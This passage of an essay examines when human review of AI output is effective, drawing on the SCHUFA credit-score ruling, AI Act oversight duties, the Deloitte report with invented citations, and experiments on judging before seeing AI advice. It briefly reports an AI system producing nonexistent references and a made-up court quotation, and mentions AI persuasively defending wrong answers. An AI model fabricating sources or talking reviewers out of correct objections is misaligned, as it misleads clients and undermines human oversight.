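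The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered such an arrangement in *Case C‑634/21* in December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose which factors it used and how it weighted them. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

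The rule had three conditions: there had to be a decision, it had to rest solely on automated processing, and it had to affect the person significantly. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the score. A computer did the calculation, which met the second condition. For the third, the court relied on the German court's account that lenders drew "strongly" on the score and refused almost all applicants with a low one. In those circumstances, producing the score was itself an automated decision.

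The court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ couldn't have demanded an explanation of the logic from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing. The bank would have had to explain it, but it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates a score.

The ruling doesn't ban credit scores. The GDPR allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, provided there are safeguards such as the right to have a person intervene. According to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the German court still had to examine whether national law contained a valid exception.

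The ruling also depends on how lenders behave. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, the CJEU relied on the German court's description of that behaviour. A lender whose staff often approved people with low scores might be in a different position. The court set no percentage at which a lender counts as drawing strongly on a score.

A percentage would be hard to interpret anyway. Suppose a bank's staff refuse 97% of applicants with low scores. If they would have refused 95% of them on income and debts alone, the score changes few decisions. If they would have refused only 40%, it changes more than half. The bank's records would show 97% in both cases. Showing staff random scores, as the farm experiment did with its agents' preferences, would distinguish the two cases, but no bank could do that to real applicants.

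The GDPR protects individuals, so the ruling gives the furniture retailer no rights over Tom's report. But the court's approach is useful outside data protection. The court looked at what settled the outcome, even though somebody else had formally made the decision.

### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system "effectively" while it is in use, according to the legal text in INNOQ's *Article 14*. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system so that overseers can understand its capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, and "remain aware" of automation bias. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

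*EU AI Act human oversight* points out that Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to ensure that overseers have competence, training, authority and support. When a system identifies people by their biometric data, *Article 14* says that at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as border control.

This list is much closer to what a good reviewer needs than just having a person present. However, it describes what overseers must be able to do, and someone can be able to override a system but never look closely enough to see a reason to. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection. For example, BCG's warnings about GPT-4 don't seem to have helped its consultants with the Kleding case.

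Regulators will also have trouble telling whether a company has complied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer recognises automation bias or understands a system well enough.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The National Law Review gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI built into regulated products, AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives 2 August 2028. A table by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties. Advice to a retailer about opening shops would not normally count as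 high-risk, so Tom's firm will probably have to set its own standard even after 2027.

### Gates and switches

"Human in the loop" can describe someone who must approve every decision or someone who can interrupt a system that otherwise runs by itself. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, separate the two by asking what would happen without the person. Her involvement is constitutive if the process can't produce a decision without it, and corrective if the process produces decisions by default and she can prevent or change them. They compare the constitutive role to a gate and the corrective one to a switch.

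Suppose the retailer uses an AI to set prices. New prices might reach the shops only after a manager approves them, or they might go out at midnight unless she cancels them. On an ordinary evening, she may look at the same screen for the same ten minutes in either case. But if she is ill, yesterday's prices stay in place when her approval is required, whereas under the other arrangement the new prices go out without anyone having seen them.

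Tom had to sign the report before it could go to the client, but this didn't ensure that its content depended on him. If he had signed everything he received, he would still have been a constitutive part of the process by Baum and Laux's definition, even though the AI would have determined every recommendation.

Baum and Laux make much the same point about the law. The GDPR's wording seems to require a person's approval before a decision takes effect, which someone who approves everything can provide. They think Article 14 of the AI Act requires a prepared and capable person who can intervene, and that this can protect people better than an approval step where nothing is ever refused. That seems right when effective intervention is compared with poor approval. A good approval step has an advantage over both, because a decision waits if the reviewer is inattentive or absent.

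They also say that oversight is corrective by definition, so a person who must approve each decision isn't acting as an overseer when she approves one, although she can hold both roles. This is partly a choice of words. A manager who studies the proposed prices and refuses the bad ones is doing what most people would want from an overseer, whether or not the software requires her approval. The distinction is useful in practice because a firm should know what happens when the reviewer does nothing.

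### Deloitte's missing books

In July 2025 an Australian government department published a report on its welfare compliance system. It had agreed to pay the consulting firm Deloitte 440,000 Australian dollars for the work. In October the Associated Press reported that the document cited academic works that don't exist and contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, had noticed the errors. One reference credited a professor at his own university with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field.

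In a corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a generative AI system, and it agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. Deloitte didn't tell the Associated Press whether AI had produced the errors, though invented references are a well-known fault of such systems. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

Whatever review took place before publication left the false references in. The news agency's account doesn't establish who at Deloitte approved the report, whether that person read it first, whether anyone was assigned to check the references, or how closely the department read the report before publishing it.

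References are among the easiest things in a report to check. At two minutes each, a reviewer can look up 150 of them in five hours, without redoing the analysis or knowing much about welfare law. A review that misses a nonexistent book is unlikely to be reliable on harder questions, such as whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

The department's statement about the recommendations is also less reassuring than it seems. The recommendations could be sound if they rest on an examination of the compliance system rather than on the false references. But leaving them unchanged when the references were removed doesn't show that they do.

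### What a signature secures

A required signature does some of the jobs that people expect of it and leaves others undone.

| | From the signature alone | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Over whether the decision takes effect | A part in framing the question and finding options |
| A veto | On paper | Time to act and freedom to refuse |
| An answerable person | Someone to hold liable | Enough information to explain the decision |
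| Acceptance by others | Often | Very little |
| Detection of errors | No | Time, information and competence |
| Independent judgment | No | A view that doesn't come from the AI |

**Authority.** Tom could have stopped the report from going out by refusing to sign it. He had far less control over what it recommended, because he could choose only among options he knew about. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, notes that a person can remain responsible for the final decision while the system shapes her judgment by redirecting her attention and confidence. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that when military AI agents interpret battlefield data, they can leave human judgment with no real effect on that part of the process.

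Final confirmation can give a person a veto, but this requires time before the decision takes effect and a boss who doesn't punish people for using it. A veto can be valuable even if nobody uses it. Baum and Laux point out that when someone watches and rightly doesn't intervene, the output stays the same, but that person would have stopped a faulty one.

In the pricing example, suppose that on one night in 1,000 the AI makes an error that would cost the retailer €400,000, and that the manager would catch half of such errors. Her veto is worth

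1/1,000 × 1/2 × €400,000 = €200

a night, far more than ten minutes of her time, although she will use it about once in five and a half years.

A manager who never looks at the screen has a very similar record. Over 200 nights, the attentive manager has about a 90% chance of cancelling nothing, and the inattentive one is certain to cancel nothing. The retailer could find out which it has by occasionally inserting a false price, such as €9 for a €900 sofa, and blocking it before it reaches the shops. An attentive manager would catch about five out of ten of these, so one who caught none almost certainly wasn't looking.

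A signature gives the client a person to hold responsible. Deloitte had to correct its report and refund part of its fee, which no one could have demanded of the software. But answering for a decision can also mean explaining it, and the person who signs may be unable to. The lender in the SCHUFA case could tell OQ that her score was too low, but probably not why. Tom can repeat the reasons in his report, but if the client's board asks why he didn't consider buying the local chain, he will have to admit that it never came up.

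**Acceptance by others.** The savings bank's customers followed advice more readily when a banker was involved, even though she hadn't made it more accurate. They had read that she always made the final decision, so they might respond less to a banker who only approves an AI's advice. Customers can't see how carefully the banker worked, so a firm can gain much of this acceptance without paying for a careful review. Acceptance is therefore poor evidence that a review is working.

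**Detection of errors.** Time often sets the limit. Suppose a reviewer has to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes six minutes, she can do 80 and must wave the rest through. If each check finds 80% of errors and she can't tell in advance which decisions need one, she will catch 16% of the errors:

80/400 × 0.80 = 0.16

The manager who hired her may believe that a person has checked all 400.

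More time wouldn't help a reviewer who lacked information. A loan officer who sees only a score can't discover that it rests on someone else's unpaid bill. She would need the underlying entries, and perhaps a conversation with the applicant. Competence matters too, as it did when Rudge recognised that a professor he knew of was an unlikely author for the book. And a reviewer who finds an error still has to hold her position if she raises it with the AI and it defends itself persuasively.

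Experience alone wasn't enough for the savings bank's staff to improve on the AI, so a firm that wants its reviewers to catch errors should ask what information they have or can get that the AI can't.

**Independent judgment.** The bankers had views of their own because they recorded them before seeing the AI's ratings. A signature at the end doesn't show whether the signer has an independent view. Baum and Laux describe a doctor supervising an AI that warns of patients in danger. After long use, the AI's way of assessing risk has become part of her own, so even when she overrides it, she judges partly by its standards.

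An independent view needn't be more accurate than the AI's to be useful. Suppose a banker and an AI are each right about 70% of loans, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in

0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 84%

of cases. When they disagree, the bank knows that the loan needs a closer look, perhaps by a second banker. If the banker simply copies the AI, they agree on every loan and are right 70% of the time, exactly as if she weren't there.

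In practice the gain would be smaller than 14 points, because people and AI systems that work from the same facts tend to make some of the same mistakes. For example, both will probably fail to predict a default by a borrower with a high income and a steady job.

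## Asking for the person's own judgment first

A firm could easily ask a person for an independent judgment first, as the researchers did at the savings bank, but this may not improve the final decision. If the AI's answer differs from hers, she still has to decide how much weight to give each.

### Judging before or after the AI

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) compares people who judge before seeing the AI's output with people who judge after. Its procedure is modelled on RisCanvi, a system that estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see RisCanvi's estimate first and then confirm or change it. According to research the paper cites, they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time.

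In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases. For each case, they read seven witness statements that all pointed to guilt or all pointed to innocence. A supposed AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, agreeing with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicting them in the third. About half the participants gave their own rating (high, medium or low) before they saw the AI's, and then confirmed or changed the AI's rating. The others confirmed or changed the AI's rating first and then gave their own.

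| Correct when the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, with the AI's rating off the screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Confirming or changing the AI's rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

The 29-point gap in the top row measures the harm a wrong AI does rather than the benefit of judging first, because the people who scored 66.2% had not yet seen the AI's rating for that case. Once they saw it, their accuracy fell to 43.2%. The remaining 9-point advantage for judging first could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26), with a plausible range from about 7 points worse to 25 points better.

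Few people adopted the AI's answer. Of the 74 who judged first, 32 finished with the right rating, 10 with the AI's, and 32 with "medium". Many seem to have compromised between the AI and the seven witnesses, who all contradicted it.

Seeing the AI's answer first helped people when the AI was right, so a firm that hides the answer also withholds good advice. In the first experiment, 63.2% of people who had seen the AI's ratings correctly judged both cases in which the AI was right, compared with 35.1% of people who had not seen them.

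The second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases and clearer witness statements. The AI was wrong in three of the cases. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who had not seen the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, and those who had seen its wrong rating put it at 28. But judging first made little difference once people had seen the rating. Of those who had judged first, 31.3% were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong, against 29.5% of the others. Seeing a correct AI rating first also no longer helped.

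Agudo and colleagues describe two earlier experiments, one on defendants awaiting trial and one on the carbohydrates in meals, in which people who judged first did better. The evidence is mixed, but a recorded answer looks like weak protection on its own. The analysts in the farm experiment often switched even after stating a preference. The students in Ren's study accepted less wrong advice when they had to give a reason as well as an answer, so what the person writes down may matter.

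### An AI that comments on the person's reasoning

Writing down their own view first might help people more if the AI then worked from that view instead of arguing for its own answer. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an assistant called ExtendAI to do this and compared it with RecommendAI, which makes recommendations straight away.

The 21 participants traded exchange-traded funds (baskets of investments that trade like a single share) on a simulated platform. Most had invested in such funds before. They built a portfolio for an imaginary, rather cautious 40-year-old. They used one assistant for the first round of trades and the other for the second, in random order. Both assistants ran on GPT-4o.

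RecommendAI listed funds to add or drop when participants pressed a button. With ExtendAI, participants first typed which trades they planned and why, and the assistant then inserted its comments into their text in bold. One participant planned to buy one of two biotechnology funds, and ExtendAI pointed out that the funds had different focuses and that holding both would spread the risk. The researchers had told ExtendAI to avoid recommending specific funds.

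| | ExtendAI | RecommendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Funds examined, out of 31 | 19.7 | 12.9 |
| Felt they gained new insights | 52% | 67% |
| Confident in the decision | 67% | 86% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 67% | 43% |
| Preferred this assistant | 10 people | 11 people |

Reicherts and colleagues conclude that ExtendAI led to slightly better outcomes, but their data hardly support this. Participants added an average of 3.0 countries to their portfolios with ExtendAI and 2.3 with RecommendAI, a small gap given standard deviations of 5.9 and 4.2. RecommendAI did slightly better at spreading money across industries. Satisfaction with the result depended partly on share prices the researchers had made up. The difference in how people worked is clearer. They took twice as long with ExtendAI and examined about 50% more funds.

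The written plans also made the AI's influence easier to see. With ExtendAI, 23% of trades departed from the participant's plan. With RecommendAI, 45% of trades followed a recommendation, but participants might have made some of those trades anyway. One participant said they had already considered most of the recommendations.

Some participants disliked the typing ExtendAI required, and some found it hard to put a strategy into words. Others got comments that were too general to act on or contained nothing new. One wanted it to be "less stuck in my way of doing things". That complaint matters for Tom, because an AI that comments on a plan to open ten shops may never mention buying the local chain. One participant admitted following RecommendAI without thinking much, and others couldn't tell what its suggestions were based on.

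Participants who had already worked out a detailed plan reported the least benefit from ExtendAI's comments. One remembered "looking for sentences confirming my strategy", and another said that after so much thought "you just want to believe in your belief". People who were still making up their minds found the comments more useful.

### Explaining why the AI's choice differs

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts which answer a person would probably give and explains how the AI's choice differs from it. The researchers wanted to engage with people's own thinking without making them write it down.

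In the experiment, 628 American adults picked the best of seven exercises for a series of fictional people. Natalie, for example, is 62, wants stronger muscles and more flexibility, and likes indoor group activities. The system predicts that many people would choose resistance training for her, while the AI suggests pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of pilates. The contrastive explanation is that resistance training may build more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility, the point that someone who chose resistance training had probably missed.

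Everyone answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The last five measured independent skill, and the researchers adjusted those scores for how people had done on the first five.

| | Correct on the 14 questions | Correct alone afterwards | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | About 30% | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% | 58% |
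| Contrast with the predicted answer | 56% | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer | 57% | 43% | 59% |

Contrastive explanations based on a prediction of the person's answer improved independent skill by 8 percentage points over ordinary explanations, with no significant loss of accuracy while people had the AI's help. That is less than half a question on a five-question test. People took the test straight after practising, so nobody knows whether the gain lasts. The advantage over people without AI is probably slightly inflated, because Buçinca and colleagues excluded participants who scored below 20% with the AI but don't mention applying the same rule to the group without it.

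The people in the last row answered first and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They followed wrong advice just as often as everyone else, and they felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw a contrast with the predicted answer. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that an explanation aimed at a person's own answer is more persuasive, which could cancel the protection of having answered first. Such an explanation may be just as specific when the AI is wrong.

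The table also shows under-reliance on the AI. The AI was right on 71% of the questions, so people who copied it every time would have outscored every group in the experiment. Participants rejected too much good advice, even though they accepted more than half of the bad advice.

### Two separate judgments and a tie-breaker

Agudo and colleagues suggest using the AI as a second opinion and asking another person or a committee to examine any disagreement. The hybrid confirmation tree turns a similar idea into a rule. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, set out the steps:

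1. A person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides.

Nobody has to judge whether the AI's advice is good. The first person never has to defend or give up her answer, and the second person only has to be good at the task.

Suppose there are two possible answers, each person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and all their errors are unrelated. The result is correct if the first person and the AI are both right, or if they disagree and the second person is right:

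accuracy = ha + [h(1 − a) + (1 − h)a] × h

If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, both are right in 56% of cases and they disagree in 38%. The tree's accuracy is therefore

0.56 + 0.38 × 0.70 = 0.826

or 82.6%. A majority vote of three people would reach 78.4%. The tree needs an average of 1.38 people per case, while the vote needs 2.42, even if the third person votes only when the first two disagree.

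The tree is more accurate than the AI here because the second person is right in 70% of the disputed cases, while the AI is right in 24 of every 38, or 63%. If people were still right 70% of the time, an AI that was right more than about 84.5% of the time overall would be more accurate alone than the tree.

### When people and the AI make the same mistakes

The 82.6% figure depends on the person's and the AI's errors being unrelated, but in practice errors usually overlap. The right-hand column below shows the results when their errors overlap more but each is as accurate as before, assuming the second person is still right in 70% of the disputed cases.

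| Out of 100 cases | Unrelated errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 64 |
| Only the AI right | 24 | 16 |
| Only the person right | 14 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 14 |
| Disputes the second person settles correctly | 26.6 | 15.4 |
| Correct in total | 82.6 | 79.4 |

With overlapping errors, the tree does slightly worse than the AI alone. There are fewer disputes, and the AI is right in 16 of the 22 (73%), so the second person now does more harm than good on average. If the person also makes every mistake the AI makes, the AI is right in every dispute and the tree's accuracy falls to 77%.

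Overlap also makes agreement less reassuring. In the left-hand column, 6 of the 62 agreed answers (about 10%) are wrong. In the right-hand column, 14 of 78 (18%) are wrong, and no second person looks at them.

If the two people tend to make the same mistakes, the second person is also less useful as a tie-breaker. Berger and colleagues found that people's answers resembled each other's more than they resembled the AI's in five of the six datasets.

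### Tests on past decisions

In those six datasets, which covered skin cancer, deepfake videos, political forecasts and criminal rearrests, the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28 to 44% fewer human decisions. But it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six, as expected from the calculation with overlapping errors.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and decides. They used ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human decisions. The tree was more accurate in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and by 4.45 points when they pooled the data.

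The researchers worked out what the tree would have decided by combining answers that people had already given without AI, instead of running a live trial. In a real office, the second person might know that she was settling a dispute between the first person and an AI, and might ask which answer was whose. The first person might also take less care, knowing that someone else would step in.

The disputed cases explain most of the result. On average, the person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. In every 100 cases, there were 21 disputes in which the AI was right and about 13 in which it was wrong. People who decided first and then saw that the AI disagreed adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. The second person in the tree sided with the AI in 71% of the disputes where it was right and against it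 in 47% of those where it was wrong.

These percentages allow a rough comparison of four ways to settle a dispute:

| Who settles it | Correct, out of about 34 disputes |
|---|---|
| The first person, who never changes her mind | 13 |
| The first person, after seeing the AI's answer | 17.5 |
| A second person | 21 |
| The AI | 21 |

People who had committed to an answer gained something from the AI's advice, but would have gained more by always following it. They under-relied on the AI, unlike the farm analysts, whose agent could argue with them at length. The second person did better than the first, but only about as well as the AI alone.

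When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people who received the same wrong advice, because many of the tie-breakers also got those cases wrong. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

BCG's Kleding case, which 84.5% of consultants without AI got right, shows what this could mean for advisory work. If mistaken consultants chose the same brand as GPT-4, the tree would have been right only when two consultants in a row rejected that brand:

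0.845 × 0.845 = 0.71

That is better than consultants with GPT-4, 65% of whom were right, but worse than a single consultant without AI.

A firm could also use the tree to divide work by skill, with a junior analyst judging every case and a partner judging only the disputed ones. Berger and colleagues found that the tree beat ordinary AI advice by 17 points when the first person was among the weakest third at the task and the second was among the strongest. But when the second person was from the weakest third, the tree did slightly worse than ordinary advice.

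The procedure is harder to apply to the furniture retailer. The tree only works when answers clearly match or differ, and a person and an AI could both recommend ten shops for incompatible reasons. If both were given the same three options, they could also agree on ten shops without either considering the local chain. The procedure keeps the choice between options independent, but the person would also need to make separate first judgments about how to frame the question and which options to consider.

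### People who give the AI too little weight

The strongest evidence against asking for a first judgment comes from an online experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025). People decided whether factual statements were true or false, and GPT-4o supplied a probability that each statement was true. The probabilities were calibrated, so about 90% of the statements rated at 90% were true.

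When the AI was confident, people who saw its prediction were right less often than if they had followed it. Agarwal and colleagues traced this almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own judgment. People gave the AI's prediction about the right weight but gave their own judgment too much.

Suppose a woman is 70% sure that a statement is false, and the AI gives a 95% probability that it is true. If half of all statements are true and the two judgments are independent, the odds that this one is true are

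(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.30 / 0.70) = 8.1

to 1, or about 89%. She should answer "true". But if she treats her hunch as though it were 96% reliable, the odds fall to 0.8 to 1 and she answers "false". She can trust the AI exactly as much as it deserves and still overrule it when she shouldn't.

People also put less effort into assessing a statement when the AI was confident, though this only slightly affected the quality of their own judgments. They both leaned on the AI and underused it, which is possible because someone can search less carefully and still have too much faith in the little she finds.

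The best procedure in this experiment was to let the AI decide alone when it was confident and leave the uncertain statements to people. Showing people the AI's prediction for those uncertain statements barely improved their accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that an ideal rule for combining each person's own estimate with the AI's would do barely better than this procedure, so there was little to gain from collecting people's views on every statement. If a person had to make every decision, showing the AI's prediction gave clearly better results than hiding it.

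Better models weaken the case further. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the best procedure would still have people handle a substantial share of the statements, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI.

These findings depend on knowing when the AI is likely to be right. Fact-checkers can compare its stated confidence with thousands of known answers, but a consulting firm usually can't. If the firm let its AI settle every case where it sounded confident, advice like GPT-4's on Kleding might go straight to the client.

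### What a first judgment costs

Asking for the person's own judgment first takes time. ExtendAI roughly doubled the length of an investment decision, and any procedure that asks for a full analysis first gives up much of the time an AI could save. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the alternative. In the example with unrelated errors, adding an AI and a tie-breaker to one person's work takes 38 extra human judgments per 100 cases and prevents 12.6 errors, or about three judgments per error prevented. Compared with using the AI alone, the same procedure takes 138 human judgments to prevent 2.6 errors, or about 53 per error. At ten minutes per judgment, that is almost nine hours to prevent one error, which a hospital might gladly spend to avoid a missed cancer but a website sorting book reviews would not.

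When the AI is much more accurate than people, a procedure that protects their judgments also preserves their mistakes. In one dataset in *Beyond AI advice*, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone, while the AI was right 87% of the time. In three versions of that task where people received explanations, the tree did worse than people with the AI's help, because its tie-breaker was little better than chance. Asking these people to judge first might still teach them something, but it would be a poor way to find fake reviews.

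A firm could ask for a first judgment on only a random tenth of its routine cases and compare those judgments with the AI's answers and the final decisions. This would show how often people change their minds and, where the outcome is known, whether they were right to. The other cases would take no longer than before.

For a single large decision, such as the retailer's expansion, the time taken matters less than the risk of committing to a poor first view. If Tom spent two weeks building a case for ten shops, he might dismiss every objection from the AI as noise, as some of the investors did. The investors who were still undecided found ExtendAI's comments more useful, which suggests asking for a rough view early. Before opening the AI's text, Tom could take half an hour to write down what he thinks the question is, every option he can think of, a sales forecast and what would change his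 mind. He would then have little to defend. Nobody in these studies tested so short a note, though, and it would include the local chain only if Tom thought of it himself.
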